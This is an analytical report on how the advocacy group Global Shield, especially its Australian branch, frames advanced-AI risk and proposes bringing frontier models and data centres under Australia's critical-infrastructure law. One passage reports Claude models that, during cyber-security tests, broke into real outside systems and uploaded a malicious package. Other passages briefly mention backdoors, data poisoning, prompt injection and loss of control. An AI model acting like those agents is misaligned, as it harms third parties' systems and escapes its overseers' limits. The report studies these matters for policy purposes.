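# How Global Shield treats risks from advanced AI

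## Global Shield and its account of AI risk

Global Shield is a non-profit organisation that lobbies governments to reduce global catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of events severe enough to set back human civilisation worldwide. It treats advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as one such risk, alongside more familiar ones such as nuclear war and severe pandemics, and asks governments to prepare for all of them together. It is based in Washington, DC, and has a branch in Australia and a director for policy on NATO, the Western military alliance. In Idealist's *Global Shield*, a listing for people seeking work in the non-profit sector, the organisation describes itself as the first international advocacy organisation devoted to global catastrophic risk.

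### Launch, money and lobbying

Global Shield's launch was funded partly through Founders Pledge, a charity that advises company founders on their giving. Six Founders Pledge members and the charity's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund gave the new organisation a $550,000 grant. According to Founders Pledge's *Reducing global risks*, the team had an urgent funding gap, and the grant let it keep working and launch.

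In September 2024 Global Shield hosted a policy summit in the US. Members of Congress met staff from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and RAND, a research institute, to discuss how to carry out the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, a 2022 law that requires the US government to assess such risks. Founders Pledge also reports that Global Shield worked with Congress to mandate a new review of continuity of operations plans, which set out how government agencies keep working through a disaster. Founders Pledge funds Global Shield, so it has reason to present the group's work favorably, and "worked with" leaves unclear how much Global Shield contributed to the mandate. Neither project was specifically about AI, though continuity plans would also matter after an AI disaster.

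A larger sum came from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which recommended two grants totalling $2.32 million over two years, initially for work in the US and Australia. It listed the grants under both its focus areas of potential risks from advanced AI and biosecurity, without dividing the sum between them. So at least one funder with an AI programme considered general catastrophe policy a reasonable use of its AI funding.

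Global Shield's US lobbying record does not mention AI. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs, Inc. (formerly known as Global Shield)* lists the registered issue as emergency planning and global catastrophic risk management. AI policy would fit within that issue, so the omission is weak evidence about the organization's priorities. Three of the four listed lobbyists had worked in Congress or federal agencies, one as FEMA's director of individual and community preparedness.

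Global Shield also publishes a newsletter on policy, news and research about global catastrophic risk. It recommends five other newsletters to its readers, according to Sidestack's directory entry, *Global Shield's Newsletter*. One of them, *AI Policy Perspectives*, comes from members of Google DeepMind's policy team. The others cover geopolitics, US policymaking, foreign affairs and existential risk.

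The Australian branch has set out its views on AI at much greater length, in submissions to Australia's Department of Home Affairs. The Washington office may not share all of these views.

### Catastrophic risk and the all-hazards approach

Lists of global catastrophic risks vary slightly between authors. RAND's *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), a newsletter about a report by RAND researchers, names six: nuclear war, pandemics, AI, abrupt climate change, supervolcanoes, and collisions with asteroids or comets. The researchers found that these risks, taken together, had grown in recent years and would probably grow further over the next decade.

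The Australian branch uses a lower threshold. Global Shield Australia's *Submission to the Consultation on the Independent Review* (December 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one of significant harm to Australia's security, economy or society beyond the country's existing capacity to respond. An AI failure that stopped Australian payments and hospital systems for a fortnight could meet this definition even if other countries were unaffected. Such a failure is also much easier to imagine, and to raise with a government department, than the end of human control over machines.

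An all-hazards approach prepares for every source of disaster through shared assessments, plans and powers, instead of a separate policy for each. One argument for it, from Sepasspour (2023) in *A new “all-hazards” approach for reducing multiple catastrophic threats*, is that seemingly unrelated threats have common drivers such as geopolitical competition, economic growth and technological advancement. Another, from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) report *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk*, is that policy often addresses one risk at a time and so misses measures that would reduce several at once.

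A hospital that loses power needs the same generator and fuel whether the cause is a solar storm, a cyberattack or a faulty AI system in the grid's control room. A government that pays for them once has prepared for all three, including the AI failure, whose probability nobody knows how to estimate. This seems to be the best argument for handling AI in this way. It applies less well to prevention than to coping with damage, because stored fuel doesn't make an AI system safer, just as it doesn't stop a virus from spreading.

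### The SOCI Act

Global Shield Australia ties most of its AI proposals to one law, the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 (SOCI Act). Critical infrastructure means the assets and services whose failure would seriously harm a country's society, economy or defence. Operators under the Act must keep a written risk management program that identifies the material risks to their asset and sets out how they will reduce them. The rules for these programs list hazards such as a stoppage or slowdown of the asset, a substantial loss of access to it, and interference with it. The Act also gives the government last-resort powers to direct operators or intervene in a serious incident, and reforms in 2024 extended some of those powers from cyber incidents to all hazards. The Australian government has chosen to manage AI adoption through existing laws for each sector, so Global Shield Australia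 concludes that the SOCI Act is the primary framework for AI risks to infrastructure.

### AI as a source of catastrophe

The December 2025 submission lists nuclear conflict, severe climate change, pandemics, cyberattacks, and AI misuse or malfunction as sources of catastrophic risk. The AI entry therefore covers both deliberate harm by people using AI and harm from AI systems that fail without anyone intending it. Global Shield Australia also says that Australia is especially exposed, partly because it increasingly depends on AI systems that foreigners run or regulate and relies on international supply chains.

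The list does not explain how AI would cause a catastrophe. Global Shield Australia's *Submission to the Department of Home Affairs’ Consultation on Horizon 2* (August 2025) gives more of an explanation. Horizon 2 is a stage of Australia's 2023–2030 cyber security strategy, and the department had asked which trends would shape cyber security over the next few years. The branch answered with six trends in AI, so its account of AI risk starts from computer security.

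Two of the trends concern what people can do with AI. Frontier AI models, general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability, could already help attackers find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. They could also produce malware and improve phishing messages aimed at a particular person. The branch expected these abilities to grow and to give novices access to advanced tools. It listed deepfakes as a separate trend. These realistic synthetic images, audio and video threaten to erode trust in digital channels and the media.

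Another trend is agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and act with little or no human supervision. Companies were moving such agents into everyday products. Global Shield Australia warned that, without proper supervision, agents could exploit known misconfigurations, discover new vulnerabilities and increase the speed and scale of attacks. The wording leaves unclear whether someone has told the agent to attack. It could equally describe an agent that breaks into a system because that is the quickest way to finish an innocent task.

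The other three trends concern dependence on AI. A small number of overseas firms develop the most capable models, so one flaw can affect many users in different sectors, and a foreign regulator's decision can affect Australia. Energy, healthcare, transport, finance and government are all integrating AI into their systems. The branch grants that this brings enormous potential benefits, including faster detection of attacks, but it also gives attackers more points to attack and creates new kinds of failure. A model may state falsehoods, learn from poisoned data, or obey an instruction hidden in a document it reads (a prompt injection). Lastly, safety testing lags behind capability. The branch says the resulting lack of trust could slow the uptake of AI or lead to inappropriate deployment, which is a fairly mild harm for an organisation that works on catastrophes.

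After the trends come five "strategic factors" for the government to act on. One is geopolitical uncertainty in the region, and the rest are about AI:

- Government and industry should treat a model as a supply chain, with its weights (the numbers that training produces), training data, evaluation suites, prompts and fine-tuning as parts whose origin someone can trace.
- Australia will probably import its advanced AI and may end up following rules made elsewhere. It could build its own industry of third-party assessors, who would test systems for safety, resistance to misuse and controllability.
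- Australia should follow research on alignment, the work of making AI systems act in line with human interests, and fund it where appropriate.
- The government should assess and plan for catastrophic incidents that AI makes possible.

The factor on alignment has weaker support than its wording suggests. The branch says the science of making AI "provably aligned" is advancing, but it cites a programme thesis, which sets out what a funder hopes to achieve. David Dalrymple wrote the thesis for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British research funder. The list's entry on catastrophic incidents names no scenario, so readers have to infer one from the six trends. The most likely candidate is a failure that spreads through infrastructure, because that is where the branch gives a worked comparison.

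### Concentration, integration and silent failure

The comparison is with CrowdStrike, a cyber security company. In July 2024 a single faulty update to its software disabled around 8.5 million Windows devices worldwide, a figure Global Shield Australia took from the BBC. Many organisations had installed the same product, and it failed for all of them at about the same time, with no attacker involved.

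In December the branch returned to the CrowdStrike failure and named three hazards of using AI as infrastructure. The first is concentration. If a few models power services across many sectors, a fault in one could cascade through the economy. The second is deeper integration, which makes the first worse. Older software ran alongside the business, but AI increasingly informs or makes operational decisions, with less human oversight. The third is "silent failure", in which an AI system keeps working while its outputs are subtly wrong. Global Shield Australia estimates that this could go undetected for hours or days, whereas CrowdStrike's failure was obvious because the machines crashed.

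The comparison is good evidence that shared software can turn one company's mistake into a worldwide outage, but it doesn't show how often AI models fail or whether the same fault would affect everyone using a model. Two banks using the same model may give it different instructions and apply different checks, so a fault that ruins one bank's results could leave the other's unaffected. A provider that runs its model centrally can also restore an earlier version for all its customers in one step, once someone has noticed the problem.

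Silent failure is the most original of the three hazards, and it is hard to handle in an all-hazards plan. Emergency plans usually start from a visible event, such as a power cut or a halt in payments. If a bank's fraud-detection model began to let through slightly more bad payments each hour, no such event would prompt anyone to use the plan. The hazards in the SOCI rules that the branch cites (stoppage, slowdown, loss of access, interference) do not obviously describe this case either. All-hazards planning therefore needs an addition specific to AI, such as routine checks of a model's outputs against an independent source.

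The same submission also lists hazards inside the model itself. Someone may corrupt the training data to plant hidden instructions or behaviours that lie dormant until something activates them, build in a backdoor that hands over control under specific conditions, or steal the model's weights. The list also includes loss of control, where an advanced model behaves in ways that its operators cannot reliably predict, monitor or constrain. This is the hazard that most concerns people who fear for human survival, but the definition also covers far smaller problems, such as a customer service agent that issues refunds for reasons its owner cannot work out. The branch lists loss of control beside data theft as a hazard that a risk management program should address, which leads to its proposal to bring data centres and models under the SOCI Act.

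### AI in the NATO work

AI has a much smaller place in the one substantial piece on NATO, *From Tehran to Brussels*, which Jobe Solomon wrote in 2026 for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. RUSI's profile *Jobe Solomon* lists the author as Global Shield's Director of NATO Policy and mentions earlier senior roles at the Pentagon. The commentary states that the views are the author's own.

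Solomon writes about Article 3 of the NATO treaty, under which members build up their own resilience, and a 2025 pledge to invest up to 1.5% of GDP in areas such as infrastructure, network security and civil preparedness. He wants clear public rules on what counts towards the 1.5%, so that governments cannot relabel unrelated spending. He discusses AI in one sentence, after mentioning the migration crisis, COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine. He writes that breakthroughs in AI and other dual-purpose technologies have lowered the barriers for non-state actors to cause catastrophic harm. The Australian branch similarly worries about novices with advanced tools. Solomon does not mention malfunction or loss of control, and none of his recommendations is specific to AI. If allies followed his advice, their better general preparedness would leave them somewhat better prepared for an AI disaster.

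### The warnings of August 2025 and the events of 2026

The Australian branch wrote its six trends in August 2025, and by late 2026 there was something to check two of them against.

Global Shield was largely right about AI-assisted attacks. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in them since September 2026 (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, November 2026). Attackers had paired automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models, much as one would expect if advanced tools were reaching more people. But the centre also judged that the attacks were not novel, only faster, cheaper and more persistent, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. These findings support the branch's interest in ordinary risk management by operators more than the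 fear of novices exploiting unknown flaws.

The forecast was also a safe one, since Global Shield Australia itself quoted a June 2025 factsheet in which the Australian government's infrastructure security centre called it almost certain that AI would make parts of cyber intrusion more effective and efficient. In Australia, Insurance Business' *AI will make cyber outages inevitable* (2026) reported in October that incidents were surging and that medium-sized firms had lost 45% more per attack in 2025–26. Higher losses per attack could have several causes, so the figure is weak evidence about AI.

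The warning about unsupervised agents more closely matches recent incidents. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described four of them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). During cyber security tests, Claude models broke into real outside systems. Their instructions had described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no evidence that they had tried to conceal their actions. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reported that hacks by rogue AI agents also prompted two members of the US House of Representatives, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, to introduce an AI Kill Switch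 Act.

These incidents support the general worry that an agent without adequate supervision can do real damage to someone else's systems. But the branch had warned about agents in business and consumer products, where the company using the agent can at least supervise it. Anthropic's models got out during tests. Even an Australian power company with an excellent risk management program would have had no say in how those tests were set up.

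## AI in national risk assessment and crisis planning

Global Shield Australia wants the Australian government to regularly assess which disasters could disable the country's infrastructure and how much damage each would do. It recommends learning from the UK and the US, which already carry out national assessments. Both countries have had difficulty fitting AI into these assessments.

### The British register

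The UK's National Risk Register is the public version of an internal government assessment. The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register* website lists 89 risks in nine themes, the same figures Global Shield Australia takes from the 2025 edition. Officials write scenarios for the risks, including reasonable worst cases, and rate their likelihood and impact. Planners can then compare a pandemic, an earthquake and a terrorist attack on one chart and decide which to fund first.

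Loss of control over an AI system is hard to put on such a chart because there is no record of past cases from which to estimate its likelihood. Asked in a parliamentary question in February 2026 whether the next edition would include it, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, made no commitment. He replied that the 2025 register refers to AI as a chronic risk, the government's term for a medium- to long-term challenge, and that the science and technology department keeps a separate AI risk register, which includes loss of control. The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* also has chapters on the use and capability of AI and on the dominance of global technology companies.

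The next edition appeared on 14 July 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) announced that the register had gained seven risks and lost one, the disruption of Russian gas supplies. The new risks include cyberattacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems, which the announcement links to the rapid spread of more sophisticated AI. Another is "digital resilience failure", which draws on the CrowdStrike outage. A worldwide failure of a popular AI model would fit well under that heading.

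The British example only partly supports an all-hazards approach. Officials compare most dangers side by side but put loss of control in a separate register. This means they don't have to invent a likelihood for it, but an emergency planner who works only from the main register may never prepare for it.

### The American Act

The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires risk assessments that cover a much longer period. Its text, in *Title 6—Domestic Security* of the US Code, requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to report to Congress within a year and every ten years after that. Each report must include expert estimates of the combined catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences estimated separately. It must also estimate the risk from each of the most concerning threats, where that is feasible and credible, forecast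 whether the overall risk will rise or fall over ten years, and explain what limits the Secretary's ability to judge these risks.

The Act's definition of catastrophic threats covers "intentional or accidental threats arising from the use and development of emerging technologies", without naming AI. Because it includes "development", the definition would cover an accident during the testing of a model that the public has never used, if the consequences were severe enough.

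RAND researchers supplied the assessment, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024). It reported growing risk for all six dangers together, so that finding alone can't show how much of the increase came from AI. The Act's next deadline is in December 2033.

RAND returned to AI well before then. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 US experts which measures would do most to prevent an AI catastrophe. They used a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. The study covered cyberattacks, the misuse of AI to make biological weapons, and loss of human control. Its starting point was that nobody is sure how well the existing safeguards work.

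The Act also requires federal emergency plans to add an annex on how to meet people's basic needs after a catastrophe, including one that takes several levels of critical infrastructure offline for a long time.

### The proposed section 60A

The Australian government's Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre publishes an Annual Risk Review of critical infrastructure, which ranks some risks by plausibility and damage. In August 2025 Global Shield Australia asked for future editions to include credible catastrophes such as "AI-enabled systemic failures", a fairly small change. By December it wanted the law to require a National Critical Infrastructure Risk Assessment, and it had drafted the clause as a new section 60A of the SOCI Act.

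Global Shield Australia's draft would require the Secretary of Home Affairs, the department's most senior official, to prepare an assessment at least once every three years. It would cover "all hazards and threats that pose a material risk" to critical infrastructure and give the likelihood and impact of each. It would also have to consider how one failure could set off others because assets, sectors and supply chains depend on one another, in Australia and abroad. The Secretary would give the assessment to the minister, who would have 15 sitting days to table it, or a declassified version, in each House of Parliament.

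The case for giving this job to the government is strong. An electricity company can plan for the failure of its own equipment, but it has no way of knowing that its bank, its phone company and the local hospital all rely on the same AI model. The government can find out by combining operators' risk management programs with intelligence and expert advice. Global Shield Australia also wants operators to be required to consult the national assessment when they write those programs, so that they learn what the government has found.

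The draft does not mention AI, but would cover it as one of "all hazards". The assessment must include anything that would significantly disrupt the "availability, integrity, reliability or security" of services. Silent AI failures damage integrity and reliability, so they would fit this definition better than the existing rules for operators.

But the draft would also let a Secretary who doubted the importance of AI leave it out or cover it in a single paragraph. Unlike the American Act, it does not require a forecast, a statement of uncertainties or consultation with experts on emerging technologies. The clause also omits the word "catastrophic", which Global Shield Australia uses when it recommends the assessment. A long list of storms, strikes and ordinary cyberattacks might satisfy it. The simplest remedy would be a rule that names AI. The draft already allows the government to prescribe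 further matters in rules, so this would not require another Act of Parliament.

### Ten doublings

Three years is a reasonable interval for floods and power station failures. For AI, one measure of the pace of change is the time horizon used by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes successfully 50% of the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 they reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

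Ten such doublings would fit into three years and multiply the starting figure by 1,024. If the trend held, an assessment that was accurate on its release would describe models with about a thousandth of the time horizon of those in use when its successor came out. This calculation is not a forecast and should not be taken too literally, since over the ten years of the American Act it gives 33 doublings and a factor of about ten billion.

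*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though the horizons themselves were less stable. Over three years, even a 10% change in the doubling time would put the growth factor anywhere from about 540 to 2,200.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, raises the deeper objection that benchmark tasks are much tidier than real work. He compared horizons inferred from models' benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* likewise warns that most jobs don't consist of well-specified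 tasks that a computer can mark. Time horizons also measure ability rather than danger, so a horizon a thousand times longer doesn't make a model a thousand times more likely to bring down a power grid.

The concern about the three-year cycle still holds even if the factor is far below 1,000. If horizons doubled only once a year, they would be eight times as long by the next edition.

Interim updates would help. The draft allows them, since it says "at least", but doesn't require them. The Annual Risk Review could include one. At METR's rate, however, even a year brings a tenfold increase, so it would also make sense to revise the AI entry after events such as a serious incident or a test that reveals a new ability. In its report on carrying out its Resilience Action Plan, the UK government (2026) describes its own risk assessments as "dynamically" updated.

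Some parts of the assessment would go out of date faster than others. Model capabilities change within months, but a water company takes much longer to rebuild its control room around a model. A map of which essential services depend on which models could therefore stay useful for most of the three years. Only the government can produce that map, whereas anyone can read METR's results.

### The crisis powers

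Part 3A of the SOCI Act gives the government last-resort powers. As Global Shield Australia describes them, they apply when a serious incident has affected critical infrastructure, or is likely to, and creates a material risk of serious harm to Australia's social or economic stability, defence or national security. The minister for home affairs can then demand information from companies and direct them to act. For serious cyber incidents, the minister can also ask the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, to step in, if the prime minister and the defence minister agree.

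Section 32, in Part 3 of the Act, can be used earlier, before an incident is under way. It lets the minister order certain infrastructure companies to do or stop doing something where there is a risk to "security".

Global Shield Australia's main complaint is that nobody knows in enough detail how the government would use these powers. It has asked for criteria, thresholds and decision procedures, including for use before a crisis has fully developed. It argues that early action may be critical against fast-moving threats such as AI failures or misuse, but acknowledges that using the powers early would be complex and politically sensitive. It therefore proposes settling the criteria beforehand, when there is time to consider them and companies can object.

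In December 2025 Global Shield Australia turned this into a request for an "operational framework" covering warning signs, who decides, how the powers fit with those of other regulators, companies' rights to compensation, and how an intervention ends. The framework would not need new legislation. The branch also wants published guidance for industry with examples of what might trigger the powers, which would give companies a reason to fix problems before the government intervenes.

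The December submission quotes five organisations to show that industry wants this too. The cyber security company Exabeam said in 2025 that the thresholds for intervention were unclear, and the Australian Banking Association wanted to know whom its members would deal with in a crisis, and in what order. But two of the five comments, from a water industry association and a cyber security research centre, date from 2020, when the powers were still a proposal. The Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre has since published some guidance, which Global Shield Australia itself cited in August. The gap is real, but probably smaller than it appears from the five quotations.

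In August, the branch also asked the government to hold regular joint exercises with infrastructure companies that go beyond ordinary incident response and simulate catastrophes, including AI-driven attacks. The December version adds that exercises should test whether the government can activate the last-resort powers across several sectors. According to the Cabinet Office, the UK plans to hold its largest home defence exercise in decades in 2027 to test its preparedness for hybrid attacks.

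An exercise that simulates an attack would do little to prepare anyone for a silent failure. A better test would give each company a few slightly odd figures and measure how long it took for any of them to compare what they had seen.

The UK's minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament in October that the government would set up a specialist capability to respond to major incidents involving agentic AI. He wanted it to prepare for systems that behave unexpectedly or act beyond their instructions. This is compatible with general crisis powers, since a minister with wide powers over infrastructure would need someone who could identify what was wrong with the model.

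### A faulty model and no attacker

A hypothetical case shows a gap in the Australian powers. Suppose most of the country's electricity networks use the same AI model to forecast demand. The developer releases an update that makes the model slightly underestimate demand on very hot afternoons, although no attack has taken place. In October, an engineer at one network notices the errors and tells the government. The minister would like every network to return to its old forecasting method, preferably before summer, until someone has tested the update.

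Section 32 allows the minister to act before any harm occurs, but the minister can't use it to deal with a bad forecast, because the section's definition of "security" doesn't cover one. That definition comes from the law that governs the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO), the domestic intelligence agency. Global Shield Australia's *Submission to the Department of Home Affairs’ Consultation on Proposed Amendments* (2026) explains that it covers espionage, sabotage, politically motivated violence, the promotion of communal violence, attacks on the defence system, foreign interference, and threats to Australia's territory and borders.

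The minister could use the power if a foreign agent had tampered with the model to produce the same errors. Whether the minister can use it depends on what caused the fault, and in a silent failure the cause may be found last.

Part 3A does not require a hostile actor, since the 2024 reforms extended some of its powers to all hazards, but it would be difficult to use in time. In October the government has an engineer's error statistics, but no blackout has occurred. The minister could argue that a serious incident is likely, which is enough if the potential harm to social or economic stability is also serious, but a network operator could reasonably object. In January, with several cities short of power during a heatwave, the minister could easily justify an order, but it would limit the damage instead of preventing it. The Signals Directorate probably still could not intervene, because its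 intervention is for cyber incidents.

Another possible route is a power the Department of Home Affairs proposed in 2026 to restrict high-risk vendors, products and services across a whole class of infrastructure companies at once. Its consultation paper concentrated on foreign ownership, control or influence. A restriction based only on those grounds would not apply to an Australian-controlled developer, even if its forecasts were just as wrong.

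### The amendments of May 2026

Global Shield Australia proposed closing both gaps with the same test. The proposal would amend section 32 to match section 35AB(1)(c), the part of the last-resort powers that refers to social or economic stability, defence and national security. It would also let the government restrict a vendor or product that poses a material risk to any of these, whoever owns it. In the electricity example, the minister could then act in October under either power if there were good enough evidence that the error threatened the country's stability.

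The branch listed some possible grounds for restricting AI products: poor training data, too little testing before release, vulnerability to prompt injection and similar attacks, weak safeguards in high-risk situations, and opacity in how a model behaves and decides. The faulty update might well have had too little testing. Opacity is a much less useful ground, because every large AI model is opaque to some degree. A minister could use it to restrict almost any of them, and it would give little help in telling a dangerous model from an ordinary one.

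Global Shield Australia writes that extending coercive powers over private companies "requires careful consideration", but it says little about what could go wrong. The main problem is that adding a much broader test to section 32 would widen the minister's power at the same time as the department's proposals weakened the procedural limits on it. At present the minister needs an adverse security assessment from ASIO and must exhaust other regulatory options. The department wanted to replace the assessment with tailored advice from ASIO and to "recalibrate" the exhaustion requirement. Global Shield Australia supported both changes, which make sense if a crisis is moving fast.

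The minister would still have to find that an order is reasonably necessary and take reasonable steps to negotiate with the company in good faith. But ASIO's expertise is in espionage and sabotage, and it may have little to say about why a forecasting model is wrong. Global Shield Australia concedes that the agency may be unable to directly address threats outside its remit, but suggests that ASIO's advice would still be informative and that the government could revisit the sources of advice "over time".

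For AI, this seems the wrong sequence. An order to stop using a model can itself do damage if the staff who ran the old system have left or the replacement is worse. If a minister, advised by an intelligence agency, ordered every network to switch forecasting methods during a heatwave, the switch might cause the blackout it was meant to prevent. From the start, the wider power should come with a requirement to consult people who have tested the model and the engineers who would have to work without it.

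## The proposal to regulate frontier AI as critical infrastructure

The crisis powers let a minister act once something is going wrong. Global Shield Australia also wants the companies that train and run the most capable AI models to have permanent duties under the SOCI Act, as power and water companies do. It set out the idea in December 2025 and pursued parts of it in February and May 2026. In June the government adopted wording close to one of Global Shield's drafting suggestions, but left data centres out of the new rules.

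### Why an infrastructure law

Australia's National AI Plan relies on existing laws instead of a general AI statute. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes how this works in the plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*. Each regulator looks for AI harms in its own field, and a new AI Safety Institute tests models and advises the regulators. Regulators are to report gaps in the law to the institute, and the government says it "will not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation is needed.

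Anyone who wants binding duties on AI in Australia soon therefore has to look for an existing law that could impose them. The SOCI Act is an obvious candidate for a group that works on catastrophes, because it already requires written risk management programs. The Department of Home Affairs, which administers the Act, also leads on national security policy for AI. But an infrastructure law mainly protects services from interruption, and much of the worry about frontier AI is about what a model might do, or help someone do, while it is running normally.

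### Four stages

Global Shield Australia argues that AI is following the path of telecommunications, from novelty to convenience to necessity, only faster. It describes four stages:

- **Stage 1 (past):** AI is an optional tool, and little happens when it fails.
- **Stage 2 (now):** Businesses need AI to stay competitive, and ordinary people increasingly rely on services that use it.
- **Stage 3 (near future):** Most infrastructure sectors use AI in their operations. The failure of a major system causes significant disruption, but alternatives exist and recovery takes days.
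- **Stage 4 (medium term):** AI is as essential as electricity. There are no ready alternatives, and recovery takes weeks or months.

In December 2025 the branch placed Australia between stages 2 and 3 and urged the government to prepare for stage 4. The branch gave no adoption figures to support the placement and no dates for the later stages.

The step from stage 3 to stage 4 is the doubtful one. A telephone network is hard to replace because its cables are in the ground, whereas a company can often switch to a rival's AI model with much less work. Stage 4 becomes more plausible if people can no longer do the work without AI. For example, a hospital would have no usable alternative if it no longer employed anyone who could plan its operating lists by hand and every rival model was overloaded because all the other hospitals were switching on the same day.

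### The Sydney data centre

Section 12F of the Act covers a data centre only if its operator uses it "wholly or primarily" to serve government bodies or other critical infrastructure entities, and the services relate to "business critical data". Global Shield Australia imagines a data centre in Sydney that trains and hosts an advanced model. Energy grids, hospitals and banks' fraud teams come to depend on the model, but so do consumer apps and small businesses.

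During training, the centre's main customer is the AI developer, so it fails the first test. Suppose that after the model's release, 30% of the centre's work is for grids, hospitals and banks and 70% is for everyone else. It still fails, because serving infrastructure is not its primary business. A much smaller centre that only stores a water company's critical records would pass. The test depends on the share of the work that goes to infrastructure, however much harm a failure would do. The Act therefore becomes less likely to cover a centre as the model it runs becomes more popular with the general public.

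Rob Nicholls, in *Submission on the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 review*, also identified AI services as a critical gap in the Act's explicit coverage. But the gap may be narrower than the Sydney example suggests. Section 51 lets the minister declare individual assets to be critical infrastructure, as a table in the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Security of Critical Infrastructure* shows. The minister could presumably use this power to bring the Sydney centre under the Act, but someone would first have to notice how many hospitals relied on it.

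Global Shield Australia would drop both tests for AI. The Act would cover any data centre that trains general-purpose frontier models or serves them to customers, regardless of who its customers are or what data it handles. The government could keep smaller centres out by setting a threshold based on the size of the models, the computing power used, or the possible consequences of a failure, though the branch doesn't suggest any figures.

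These thresholds would cover different centres. Computing power is fairly easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to how much services depend on a model. A modest model that every hospital pharmacy uses to check doses might fall below the limit, while a huge experimental model that nobody relies on would exceed it. A threshold based on consequences suits the Act better, but officials could apply it only if they knew which services depended on which models. A national risk assessment could provide that information.

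Training centres are an awkward fit for an infrastructure law. If a fire destroyed one, the developer might lose months of work, but no hospital would lose a service. The better reasons to cover training are that someone could steal or tamper with the model, or that the model could escape its developer's control. A risk management program could require someone to check, before a test, for the kind of misconfiguration behind the Claude incidents.

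Global Shield Australia suggests designating the most important AI data centres as "systems of national significance". The government can require their operators to prepare for cyber incidents, run exercises and assess vulnerabilities. These extra duties cover only cyber security, though a data centre can also fail for other reasons, such as a loss of cooling. The branch wants to add duties for all hazards, such as showing that a service can keep running for a set time after losing a key supplier.

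### Duties for the companies behind the models

The second remedy would come later and cover the models themselves. A model would qualify once its disruption would have a severe enough impact on Australia's economic or social stability, national security or defence. Global Shield Australia suggests four indicators: how many people and essential services depend on the model, how hard it would be to replace, how long recovery would take, and how much harm a failure would do. It considers advanced models "clearly on track to meet each of these indicators".

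The indicators can conflict. For example, millions of people may depend on a model that they could replace in an afternoon. The branch includes no rule for weighing the indicators against each other. Substitutability probably deserves the most weight, since heavy use does little harm if switching is easy.

Once the Act covered a model, its provider would need a risk management program for hazards such as poisoned training data, backdoors, stolen weights and loss of control. The branch would leave industry and government to work out together which duties suit the model's developer and which suit a company that only hosts it. A host can guard the building, limit network connections and cut the power, but it will rarely know whether someone planted a backdoor during training.

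In a footnote, the branch also suggests covering models that are "wholly or primarily" used for the critical data or functions of infrastructure companies. This would repeat the problem with the Sydney data centre, because the most widely used general-purpose models would not be covered.

Providers would also have to notify the government when someone used their AI system to cause serious harm, for example by attacking Australian infrastructure. These notifications could reveal a pattern of misuse that no single victim would see. But the branch's wording, "when their AI system is used to cause serious harm", suggests a person with a harmful purpose, so it doesn't clearly cover an agent that does damage while carrying out an innocent instruction. It would be better to replace "is used to cause" with "causes or is used to cause".

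A provider can also report only the incidents it knows about. If an attacker downloads an open model and runs it on a private computer, the developer may never know. Companies already have trouble with the existing deadlines of 12 or 72 hours for reporting cyber incidents. *Independent Review of the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (Slay, 2026), the government-commissioned review to which the December submission responded, found that companies wanted a clearer definition of "becoming aware", the point at which the clock starts. An AI developer that read in a newspaper that its model might have helped an attacker would find it even harder to decide whether it had reached that point.

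### The new rules of 2026

In December 2025 the Department of Home Affairs also began consulting on stricter rules for risk management programs. Global Shield Australia's *Submission to the Department of Home Affairs’ Consultation on Proposed Enhancements* (2026) acknowledged that the question of which assets the Act covers was outside the consultation's scope. The submission instead asked that the stricter rules apply to data storage and processing assets, at least those used to train general-purpose advanced models or to host models that served critical infrastructure. Even if the department had agreed, the rules would not have applied to the Sydney centre, because the Act did not cover it.

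In March 2026 the department published a draft in its *Consultation on the Exposure Draft of the Critical Infrastructure Risk Management Program* (2026). The draft applied the stricter rules to nine types of asset in energy, water, freight, broadcasting and internet domain names, and left out data storage. The department said it had chosen sectors at heightened risk of attack by foreign states, and cited Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored group that had compromised American infrastructure. It would not consider other types of asset in this round, but encouraged their operators to follow the rules voluntarily.

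Basing a list of critical infrastructure on the targets of hostile states is narrower than an all-hazards approach would suggest. Such a list does not account for a model that fails by itself, and it is likely to include a new kind of infrastructure only after someone has started attacking it.

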